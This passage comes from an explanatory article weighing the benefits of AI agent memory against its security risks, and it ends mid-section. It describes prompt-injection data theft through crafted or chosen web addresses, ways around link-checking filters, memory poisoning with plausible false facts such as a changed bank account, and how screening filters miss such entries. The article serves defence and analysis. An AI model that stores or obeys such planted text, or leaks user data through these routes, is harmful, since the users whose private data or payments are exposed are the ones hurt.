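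ChatGPT Work can also start a task while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that eligible users can set up tasks that run when an email arrives in Gmail or someone posts in a Slack channel. The user writes the instructions in advance, but a stranger can trigger the task and supply some of the text it reads. If ChatGPT loads the profile for these tasks as it does for others, a single email could put hostile text in the same context as the user's remembered details. The agent still pauses for approval before certain actions.

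Neither Shlok nor OpenAI's page on Work says whether the main memory switch also removes the summary of recent tasks or blocks the Personal Context tool. Someone who turns memory off in ChatGPT therefore can't be sure that Work starts each task without information from earlier ones.

No comparable decision by Anthropic, Google or Microsoft is publicly known, and it is unclear whether their browser agents read memory by default. Google's changes to Gemini and Anthropic's changes to Claude Code, described earlier, apply to other products and leave memory on.

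## What users and agents lose without memory

An agent that starts every session from scratch lacks personal memory and working memory. Personal memory holds facts about the user, such as a nut allergy, a dislike of early flights or a decision to stop using a certain shop. Working memory holds what the agent learned from earlier tasks, such as how a codebase fits together, where to find a website's booking form or which repairs have already failed.

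Some tasks require an agent to remember both a fact about the user and a procedure from an earlier session. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents on 360 tasks that involved operating apps or producing files, and 303 of them required both. The researchers designed the tasks this way, so the proportion doesn't show how often real requests need both.

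### OpenAI's accuracy figures

OpenAI tested its June 2026 memory system against the two earlier versions. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results for the last two:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
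| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI's announcement describes the tests only briefly. The recall test gives ChatGPT a request that depends on something the user said in an earlier chat, such as which equipment would fit "my underwater photography setup", and checks whether it uses the relevant facts correctly. The preference test checks, for example, whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian food when a vegetarian asks for help preparing meals. The third test uses requests whose right answer changes over time, as when someone who has returned from Singapore wants dinner nearby.

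Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these numbers. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, notes that OpenAI did not publish the test questions or the full method, and that the exact percentages come from reporters who read them off OpenAI's charts.

The tests also compare memory systems only with one another. ChatGPT's recall has roughly doubled since 2024, from 41.5% according to Digital Applied, but the tests don't include a score for ChatGPT with memory off. Its recall score would probably be close to zero, because the model wouldn't have the earlier chat that mentions which camera the user owns. The other two scores might be well above zero, because some meal plans are vegetarian by chance and a model with no record of the Singapore trip won't answer as if the user were still there.

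OpenAI published a few pairs of answers with and without memory. Without memory, ChatGPT answered the photography question with a list of equipment types, explained that the right parts depended on the camera, housing and flash, and left the user to check what was compatible. With memory, it named a flash trigger that fitted the user's camera housing. The user could have supplied the missing details in one more message, so in this example turning memory off adds about a minute.

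### Personal assistance with and without memory

In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), independent researchers Mishra and Mishra gave the same agents the same tasks with and without memory. The tasks cover personal assistance, customer support and IT operations. In one session, a simulated user mentions a fact, such as a preferred meeting room, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later session, the user asks for something that depends on the fact without repeating it. A program then checks what the agent did, such as whether it booked the right room.

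Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini never completed a task that depended on an earlier session. With memory, its success rate on the simplest of these tasks was 55 to 100%, depending on the subject area and the type of memory. When a task needed nothing from earlier sessions, the agent without memory completed it 83 to 100% of the time. In a smaller test, two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored zero without memory on tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

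The result was zero because the researchers made sure the agent could find the fact only in its memory, and nobody repeated it. In daily use, a user could repeat the fact unprompted or when the agent asked, so the loss would be partly extra typing and partly mistakes.

The type of memory also made a large difference. The table shows success rates on personal-assistance tasks where the user had changed a fact since first mentioning it.

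| Type of memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Retrieval of similar text from earlier sessions | 37% | 60% | 30% |
| List of facts, overwritten when they change | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Summary, rewritten after every session | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full text of all earlier sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retrieval did badly because it often loaded the old and new facts together, with nothing to show which was current. Across all three subject areas, GPT-4.1 mini acted on the current fact in only 30 of the 55 cases where retrieval had loaded it.

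Memory added little to the cost of a session. For the simplest customer-support tasks, a session cost \$0.00046 without memory, \$0.00066 with a list of facts and \$0.00126 with the full text of earlier sessions, so even the most expensive option added less than a tenth of a cent.

Memory is less useful for preferences about how an agent should help. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four simulated users. The retrieval-based systems did no better than an agent with no memory, and one that kept notes in files did somewhat better. Even when the researchers gave the agent the correct preference, it often kept to its usual way of working. For these preferences, users of current systems may lose very little by turning memory off.

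### Long and repeated tasks

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that coding agents repeat known mistakes when they don't retain knowledge of a project's conventions, structure and earlier fixes from one session to the next.

*Stratum* (2026) measured the loss on eight real software bugs. A new agent given notes from an earlier session found the file responsible for the bug in 21 of 24 trials, while an agent with retrieval but no notes found it in 6 of 24. Median token use was also 4.5 times lower with the notes. A developer who returns to a bug the next day in a fresh session could lose about this much.

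The gain is much smaller when the new task only resembles earlier ones. In *REM* (2026), a coding agent solved 27.6% of 99 tasks with memory and 24.9% without. It did better with memory in all three repetitions, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The cost depended on the form of the memory. Giving the agent the raw transcript of a relevant earlier run raised its price-weighted token use from 452,000 to 768,000 per task and didn't help it solve more tasks. The researchers' own format, a document organised by phases of the work, reduced the cost.

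*VibeMemBench* (2026) includes only tasks where past experience had already helped an agent in a reference test, so it should favour memory. When the researchers gave that experience directly to five other models, all five needed fewer steps, and four had success rates 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points higher. But when existing memory systems had to extract and find the experience themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the same model with memory off.

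*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) reports that adding memory to an existing agent raised its average cost, and that the benefit depended on how closely the new problem was related to the project's history. Working memory is therefore most valuable when a session continues the same job. For a new bug in the same project, users of current systems may lose almost nothing by turning memory off.

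Keeping the full text of earlier sessions can work better than a dedicated memory system. In *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks spread over six sessions, where later purchases had to fit earlier ones. A small GPT-5 model chose correctly in 58% of sessions with the full text, and in 27 to 50% with five memory systems. For long web searches, which produced far more text, agents solved 6% of tasks with the full text and 10 to 24% with the memory systems. The memory systems were slower, averaging 99 to 133 seconds per session, compared with 74 for the full text. Keeping the full text is no safer than using a memory system, though, because it exposes everything the user said in those sessions.

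### A museum search and a weekly grocery order

How much a user loses depends heavily on the task. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a translation tool someone uses once, which barely needs memory, with an agent that works on a project for a month and can't do without it.

Suppose a man asks his agent which museums in Vienna open on Mondays and what they charge. The answer is public and the same for everyone. Without memory, the agent might list adult prices when he is a student, and he would have to send one more message. He loses almost nothing by turning memory off and, as with the flight to Lisbon, keeps unrelated private facts out of the session.

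Suppose a woman has her agent order groceries every Friday. Her son is allergic to peanuts and sesame, she wants to spend at most £90, and last week she rejected a cereal because of the warning on its label. If the agent has no memory, she has to repeat all of this every week, which usually takes her a minute. But one Friday she is in a hurry and writes only "the usual, plus something for lunches". With no record of the allergies, the agent adds hummus, which contains sesame.

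Occasional lapses add up. If she remembers to mention the allergies in 98% of weeks, the chance that she leaves them out at least once in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{52} \approx 0.65$$

She may still notice the hummus before anyone eats it, but the agent has given her one more thing to catch.

A careful agent would ask about allergies before ordering food. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents are poor at noticing when they need to ask. It tested them on delivery, shop and travel tasks for 56 invented users. Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4% on tasks where the agent had to notice missing information and then ask the user or look it up. DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar gaps.

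Memory would help with the grocery order, but it wouldn't make the order safe. On Mishra and Mishra's simplest personal-assistance tasks, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 80% of the time with a list of facts and 90% with retrieval. These tasks didn't involve allergies, but an agent that missed a food allergy one week in ten would be less reliable than the woman's own memory. Chen and colleagues found that agents often picked popular or highly rated items instead of ones that matched the user's preferences. She should check the basket whether memory is on or off.

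The agent also loses what it learned about the shop. It has to find the allergen information again and recheck products it accepted last week. That takes longer, but it also guards against outdated notes, since a manufacturer may have changed the recipe of a bread the agent had recorded as safe.

### Custom instructions, pasted briefs and uploaded files

A user who turns memory off can supply the missing information by writing it once in custom instructions, pasting a short brief at the start of a session, or uploading a file.

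These substitutes can work well if they contain the right facts. When Qin and colleagues gave an agent exactly the memories it needed, it completed 83.9% of the tasks that involved operating apps, compared with 22.4% when it relied on Claude Code's built-in memory. A good brief might therefore work better than automatic memory does now. However, the researchers knew in advance which facts each task required, and a user has to guess. The agent may also ignore what the user writes. When Chen and colleagues put users' correct preferences into the context, DeepSeek models still averaged only 52.7% and Claude models 51.2%.

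In *Stratum*, one model wrote the working-memory notes and a different model later used them. A developer could therefore save an agent's notes, check them for anything suspicious and paste them into a new session. This takes effort every time, and few people will keep it up on a long project.

All three substitutes put private data back into the context, as when the woman with coeliac disease had to type in her diagnosis to book a restaurant. Turning memory off protects the data only in sessions where the user doesn't supply it. In the earlier illustration of 300 sessions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful injection, if the grocery shopper's agent loads her son's allergies from memory every time, the expected number of sessions that expose them to an injection is 0.3. If she pastes them only into her 52 grocery sessions, it falls to 0.052.

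Putting the information in custom instructions loses most of this gain, since they normally apply to every chat. An uploaded file can expose more than memory would, because a letter from the boy's doctor might include the rest of his medical history along with his allergies, and an injection could expose all of it.

The substitutes keep more of the protection against memory poisoning. If the brief is in the woman's own notes and the agent can't edit it, hostile text on a product page can't get into next week's order that way. The same is true of a file if she uploads the original each time. But if she asks the agent to update the file and uploads the new version next Friday, she is running a memory system by hand, and the file can carry an attacker's text into the new session.

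### When memory makes answers worse

Remembered facts can be out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user back home in California asked for takeaway food and ChatGPT recommended places open before dawn in Singapore. An agent with no memory would have had to ask where the user was or use the device's location.

Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to an agent's memory and tested the agent on customer-support tasks. When 30% of the records were corrupted, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points with a system that combined a list of facts with retrieval. Effects on the other systems were smaller and not statistically reliable.

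An agent can also store its own mistakes. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a robot and saved each attempt with their own judgement of whether it had worked. The models sometimes recorded failures as successes. Two models did slightly better as memories accumulated, while a third improved a little on one task and got worse on another. The researchers call the overall effect inconclusive and suspect that the false records caused the decline.

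A correct memory can still be unhelpful. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the file-based system learned users' preferences but failed to limit them to the situations where they applied. Someone who wants an agent to sort photos without asking probably doesn't want it to pay bills without asking. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents duplicated more code when they could see the full source of their earlier work. The duplication rate was 70.7%, compared with 46.7% when they saw only its interfaces, the parts other code needs to use it. The agents solved about the same share of tasks either way, so a test that counted only solved tasks would have missed the extra duplication.

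Memory can also make a model agree with its user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) measured how far misconceptions expressed by simulated users pulled models away from the correct answer. Across five models and three memory systems, the effect was stronger with a memory system than with the chat history itself. Extracting memories from the conversation substantially increased it, possibly because a short entry keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it. The comparison doesn't include models with memory off, but such a model wouldn't see the misconception in a later session unless the user repeated it.

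A model can defer to a user's remembered opinions even when the user doesn't ask for agreement. *PersistBench* combined objective questions with memories containing strong or false opinions, and models repeated the bias in their answers. In some of its cases, the user claims expertise and the model defers to opinions that are clearly wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a past decision can have the same influence as a belief. An agent might tell someone who once decided to buy a fund that it's a good investment, partly because they already chose it.

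Some refusals to use memory are probably good judgement. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full text of earlier customer-support sessions, it succeeded on only 75% of the tasks where a refund amount had changed. It quoted the right amounts, then asked for a supervisor's confirmation because the only record of the change was its own messages repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark counts this as failure, but a shop worried about fraud or poisoned memories might prefer it.

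### The developers' case for memory

OpenAI calls memory central to making ChatGPT more useful. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Kantrowitz (2025) in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that AI will be able to remember everything a person has said and to read every email and document they have written, which even the best human assistant can't do. He described the aim as "infinite, perfect memory", which users could choose to have.

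Kantrowitz suggests that an assistant with memory might recall the decisions someone had discussed with it, consider how they turned out and use this to advise on a new one. A pasted brief could not easily replace that memory, because the useful details might be scattered over years of conversations. Current systems are a long way from giving this kind of advice, judging by Qin and colleagues' results.

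OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want users to rely on memory. Kantrowitz notes that someone with years of history in ChatGPT would find it hard to leave. Altman expects the same of companies that connect their data, saying "I expect that'll be pretty sticky too." Competitors have a reason to make switching easier, and Digital Applied reports that Anthropic lets users import their memories from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

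The developers may still be right despite this commercial interest. Mishra and Mishra, who had no product to sell, found large gains from memory on tasks that depended on earlier sessions. But the interest is a reason to want better evidence from OpenAI, which could run its three tests with memory off and publish the scores. OpenAI has acted against its commercial interest at least once, when it launched ChatGPT agent without memory.

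## Keeping memory and blocking outgoing data

OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that leaves memory on and instead restricts how data can leave. Zenity Labs, a security research group, points out that every theft of this kind needs a way to send the data out. If Lockdown Mode works, an injection can still make the model try to send a user's medical history to an attacker, but the attacker doesn't receive it.

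### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI announced the setting on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It was for organisations at first, and OpenAI had in mind a small group of people, such as executives and security teams, who face advanced threats. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones. Lockdown Mode turns off or restricts:

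- live web browsing, leaving only saved copies of pages
- images from the web
- deep research
- agent mode
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor
- file downloads by ChatGPT

OpenAI serves saved copies from its own store, so the site's server never receives the address or any stolen text in it. Tenable's comment-section attack would have failed at the last stage because its images would not have loaded.

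According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so if a developer uses both products, data could still leave through Codex. The page lists agent mode as disabled but doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent.

Connected apps are harder to restrict because people use them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and app actions that make changes, such as sending an email, if these conflict with its protections. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that ChatGPT could still search app data it had already copied to OpenAI, because searching that copy doesn't require a live request.

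In workplaces that manage their own accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, and not to let ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. For example, if ChatGPT can post in a channel that includes outside contractors, data could leak through that channel even if the company that runs the messaging service is trustworthy. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it increases the amount of data an attacker could steal through an injection.

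### Why blocking an exit is stronger than training a model

Training makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but a block in the surrounding software works even when the model obeys. The model can only write a command to open an address, and the software refuses to run it, whatever a malicious web page says. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a similar design for business data. It treats the model and everything the model writes as untrusted, so its guarantees hold whether a harmful request came from an attack, a model failure or ordinary work, as long as every request goes through the checkpoint.

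Defences that rely on the model or a filter have a poor record against persistent attackers. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. By repeatedly adjusting their attacks, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

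A block on outgoing data covers only the routes its designers thought of. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point found a route Lockdown Mode had left open, which OpenAI has since closed. Brinsa (18 November 2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, notes that the route was a convenience feature missing from the list of restrictions.

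This kind of failure is still easier to repair. Once OpenAI closes an exit, no wording can get data through it, whereas a model trained to resist one injection may still follow the next. But nobody can prove that every exit has been found. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data won't leak, and warns about enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and new techniques. Tenable's data theft through Bing relied on such a combination.

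### Checking links before opening them

Most people wouldn't give up live browsing, so OpenAI also uses a narrower measure that checks each address before ChatGPT opens it automatically. Users can easily miss a data leak because the visible answer may look normal. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), researchers at eBay, hid instructions in the titles and preview text that an agent fetches along with a link. Across 480 runs with a small open model, the attack had about an 89% chance of making the agent send out private data from its context.

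OpenAI introduced its first check, url_safe, in December 2023, and Tenable later got around it. OpenAI didn't publish the check's criteria. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine got through.

Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* later found that the check essentially tested whether the address already appeared in the conversation. This stops the simplest theft, where the model builds a new address containing the stolen text, but not an attacker who prepares a page for each letter, as Tenable did. Microsoft had addressed the same problem more bluntly in May 2023 by stopping Bing Chat from loading images in general.

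OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains a stricter rule, based on whether the exact address was already public. A list of trusted sites would not solve the problem of redirects, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that users might learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI checks whether an address was already public by using a crawler, a program that collects public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically open any address in the crawler's index. If an address isn't there, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address that was public before a woman mentioned her diagnosis is unlikely to contain it. If the model builds a new address that includes the diagnosis, that address won't be in the index,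 so ChatGPT won't open it automatically.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that ChatGPT also appears to accept any address the user types. Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement, but he notes that the choice of public page can still carry information, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges. If an attacker can use $K$ public pages and the agent makes $n$ requests in a known order, the number of different messages the requests can carry is

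$$K^n$$

With 36 pages, six requests can encode about 2.2 billion different values, more than the number of possible nine-digit Social Security numbers. With 1,000 pages, three requests are enough. These are theoretical limits, since the model would have to follow the scheme without mistakes and requests can arrive out of order. Still, the rule protects a long document much better than the short facts in a memory. With 1,000 pages, a single request could tell an attacker which of 1,000 illnesses someone had.

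Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make such schemes harder. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does this. He also warns that the check helps only where OpenAI's developers remember to use it, and the phone and Mac apps had been left unprotected.

Anthropic has a comparable rule that lets Claude open addresses the user entered or its search tool returned. According to Willison (2026), the rule once had an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. A researcher used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception.

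The table compares OpenAI's two current measures.

| Route out | Public-address rule | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| A new address containing stolen text | Blocked, unless the user ignores the warning | Blocked |
| A choice among public addresses | Can leak small amounts | Blocked, because browsing uses saved copies |
| An email or other action in a connected app | Not covered | Blocked on personal accounts where it conflicts with the protections; up to administrators in managed workplaces |
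| Network access in Codex | Depends on whether Codex uses the check | Not covered |

### Blocking exits compared with removing memory

Lockdown Mode protects more kinds of data than turning memory off, but it doesn't prevent memory poisoning and it disables most of what an agent can do. The comparison below assumes a personal account that uses only one of these measures.

| Threat or cost | Memory off, exits open | Memory on, Lockdown Mode |
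|---|---|---|
| Theft of remembered facts | Prevented | Blocked through the exits OpenAI has closed |
| Theft from connected apps | Still possible | Blocked through the exits OpenAI has closed |
| Poisoned memories | Can't form or act while memory is off | Can still form, and can still distort answers |
| Wrong answers caused by a hostile page or file in the current session | Still possible | Still possible |
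| Agent tasks such as bookings | Available, but the user must repeat personal details | Mostly unavailable |

The case for blocking outgoing data is stronger when an agent is connected to other apps. Turning off memory doesn't protect the password reset code in Gmail that OpenAI gives as an example. In Lockdown Mode, an injection might still get ChatGPT to look for the code in app data it's allowed to read, but ChatGPT couldn't submit the code to the hostile site.

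For theft alone, the better choice depends on where the private data is. In the earlier notation, a successful injection costs $L_m$ from memory and $L_c$ from everything else. Suppose blocking exits prevents a share $b$ of the total. Switching memory off leaves a loss of $L_c$ and blocking exits leaves $(1-b)(L_c+L_m)$, so blocking exits is better when

$$b > \frac{L_m}{L_c + L_m}$$

If memory accounts for 90% of what an injection could steal, blocking has to prevent more than 90% of the loss to protect more than switching memory off does. For someone with a large connected inbox, memory might account for only 5%, and even a block that lets a lot of data through would be better than switching memory off. The value of $b$ can fall, though, because attackers look for outgoing channels that are still open, and finding a new one can lower $b$ for everyone until the company closes it.

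The formula also leaves out memory poisoning, which is the strongest argument against relying on Lockdown Mode alone. The setting doesn't stop someone from uploading a hostile file, and OpenAI warns that instructions in the file could still affect ChatGPT's behaviour. An altered medical history, like the one in Radware's demonstration, is harmful even if no data leaves.

An instruction planted in memory during a locked chat could also take effect later, in a chat that can send data out. Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and since the setting doesn't change how memory works, that chat can presumably load memories saved in locked ones. Suppose a man uploads a hostile file to a locked chat and ChatGPT stores an instruction from it. He later unlocks one chat so that ChatGPT can research a holiday on live websites. ChatGPT could then follow the instruction while it has his other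 memories in context and a way to send them out. Nobody has published a test of this sequence, and ChatGPT might refuse to save the instruction.

Lockdown Mode has to disable agent tasks because they send data through the same channels that an attacker could use to steal it. The woman with coeliac disease wants her agent to send a restaurant a form that mentions her condition, but software that blocks all outgoing forms would block hers too. Someone who mostly uses ChatGPT to discuss uploaded documents would lose much less, mainly up-to-date search results. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes the trade-off as worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data.

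### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* offered developers a general way to decide what to give up. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

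"Changing state" means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, or start a new session with a fresh context. The name comes from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison had compared to his three conditions for data theft. Meta's version covers harmful actions as well as theft.

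Lockdown Mode mainly restricts C, while switching memory off removes part of B. Eliminating B would require a developer to remove much more, as in Meta's example of a web research assistant that has little private information beyond the user's request and whose browser starts without any saved logins. ChatGPT agent had no memory, but it could keep logins and read connected apps, so it could still have all three properties.

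The rule also allows partial restrictions. Meta's travel assistant reads the web and has access to private details, so it must ask for confirmation before making a reservation, and it can't visit web addresses it built itself. An agent could also change configuration during a session, starting with web access and no private data, then permanently losing its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies the rule to agents on company servers by blocking outgoing traffic by default.

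Willison calls the rule the best practical advice available, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data, for instance if a hostile page gets it to delete something. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition of B answers the objection but makes B much harder to remove, because a developer has to identify every sensitive system.

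The properties can also be hard to separate. Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid A by reading only messages from trusted senders. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blogger's commentary on the post, points out that spam and private letters arrive in the same inbox, so the agent first needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Meta admits that human approval can fail too, because people may confirm a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to fit badly with agents that work unsupervised in the background.

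Persistent memory causes a more basic problem, because the rule counts properties one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads hostile web pages on Monday with no private data in its context, and saves a note. On Tuesday it reads only trusted company files, loads the note and sends emails. The agent seems to have two properties on each day, but if the note contains an attacker's instructions, they can make the agent email out private data on Tuesday.

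The mbgsec commentary questions whether "changing state" includes writing to an agent's own notes, which it calls crucial for agents that keep them. If it does, an agent that can write to memory has property C even in Lockdown Mode. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies the rule in software by recording each property a session acquires, so that an agent can't drop one by asking for a new session. Its method assumes that the system discards the session's memory at the end. If an agent keeps memory, the software would have to attach this record to each saved note and apply it to every session that loads the note. Otherwise, it would treat a session as free of untrusted text even when the session had loaded notes containing some.

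## Keeping memory and controlling what is stored and recalled

Lockdown Mode restricts how data leaves but does nothing about false memories. Developers can also limit what an agent saves to memory, what it loads, and how it uses what it loads.

A joiner might use an agent to read his email and pay his invoices. In May, he receives an email saying that his timber supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. In June, he tells the agent, "Pay the timber invoice." If a fraudster sent the email and the agent saved the number, the fraudster gets the money. The email contains no command to the agent or request for private data, and real suppliers do change banks.

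| Control | When it acts | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Before storage | Whether the user wants to keep the entry |
| Screening | Before storage, before loading, or both | Whether the text looks harmful |
| Source rules | Before storage or before an action | Whether outside text was involved |
| Provenance records | At storage, at loading and before an action | Which earlier items the entry came from |
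| Separate project memory | At loading | Whether the entry belongs to the current project |
| Selective loading | At loading | Whether the task needs the entry |
| Review, expiry and rollback | After storage | Whether the entry should still be there |

### Asking the user to approve each memory

Devin and Manus, the coding agents that Rehberger compared with Windsurf, suggest memories and let the user decide whether to save them. An approval step could stop an entry that the joiner had no reason to expect, such as an instruction to copy his emails to a stranger. It probably wouldn't stop the new account number, because the story is plausible and he knows the supplier. The approval request would help more if it showed the old and new numbers side by side, along with the sender's address. But the address would be genuine if the fraudster had broken into the supplier's mailbox, so he would still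 need to ring the supplier.

Approving each memory entry also takes attention. An agent that proposed saving three facts per session would ask for approval 900 times in 300 sessions. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless entries is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The main tests of memory defences don't involve real users, so they don't measure how often people would approve a poisoned entry.

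An attacker can also exploit a reply that the user meant for something else, as Rehberger did with Gemini. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes this trick in MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on the memory of two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw saved the attacker's text in 67.9% of cases and Hermes in 76.0%. A product that relies on user approval should therefore use a button outside the conversation and display the exact text it will save.

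### Screening entries before storage

Developers could also apply existing prompt injection filters to memory. Dash and colleagues ran four of these filters on MPBench attacks and on harmless text.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

Adapting the filters to memory attacks didn't help much. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7% and CommandSans's to 61.0%, but PromptArmor's fell to 61.6%. Even with its low false-alarm rate, PromptArmor would flag about 15 harmless items for every attack it caught if one item in 1,000 were hostile.

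PromptArmor uses a large language model to detect attacks. It found 84% of those with a telltale pattern, such as an explicit instruction, but only 43% of those that, like the joiner's email, read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Its attack, GhostWriter, uses emails and calendar invitations. In one example, which closely resembles the joiner's problem, an email falsely claims that a colleague has a new address. PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of attacks phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as polite statements.

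Across five memory systems and four models, agents without a defence stored the GhostWriter text about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues then added AM-Sentry, a defence with three levels of strictness that checks whether an entry is safe and useful to remember.

At the middle level, a language model gives each proposed entry four scores from 0 to 1: its usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$, how trustworthy and identifiable its origin is $o$, and a risk score for its type $t$, which is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. An ordinary program then calculates

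$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

and saves the entry only if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. Applying this to the joiner's email exposes a gap. Contact information has a $t$ of 0.1 and an untrusted email has an $o$ of 0.2, so $V$ is 0.08. Even with a reliability score of zero, an essential detail has a $U$ of 0.6. AM-Sentry would therefore save the fraudster's account number at this level, and it would do the same if the model classed the number as a fact.

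AM-Sentry's strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that seems able to cause harm, such as by redirecting messages. It should therefore reject a number that redirects a payment. A second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first one. AM-Sentry can also screen entries again when the agent loads them and drop any that contain instructions or contradict trusted information.

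With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strictest level let through an average of 15% of hostile entries, and adding the screening step at loading reduced overall attack success to below 12%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the checklist let through 77%, but the two stages together reduced attack success to 20%. Usefulness declined only slightly. On the memory system the paper examines most closely, the score for matching reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

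These are good results, but Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. In the study Willison discussed, attackers who adjusted their wording defeated most of the published defences. The usefulness test also covered only five simulated working days. A real change of bank details can read exactly like a false one, so a screen strict enough to reject a fraudster's email would often reject a real supplier's too.

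Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no fixed filter that judges only the text can guarantee protection, because a determined attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that contains a false claim and still passes. The argument applies only to filters that let ordinary text through, since a filter that rejected everything would also stop the attack. It fits the joiner's case well, because nothing in the email shows whose account the number belongs to.

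Comparing memories avoids some of this difficulty. According to *MemSentry* (2026), A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that an agent derives from several related memories and looks for a memory that produces different reasoning from the rest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this works against a few false entries but fails when an attacker adds so many that they become the consensus. Torres and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for memories that hold plain facts, such as an account number, because there is no reasoning to compare.

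### Rules based on the source of the text

A simpler approach is to restrict text based on its source, regardless of its content. *Trojan Hippo Bench* tested several such rules on a simulated email assistant. A hostile email planted an instruction to steal whatever the user later said about a sensitive topic, such as tax. The assistant then completed 100 harmless sessions before the user raised the topic. The researchers refined the attack separately against each defence, which makes this a harder test than AM-Sentry's.

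The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory: retrieval of similar text from earlier conversations, and Mem0, which extracts facts. Usefulness is the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task.

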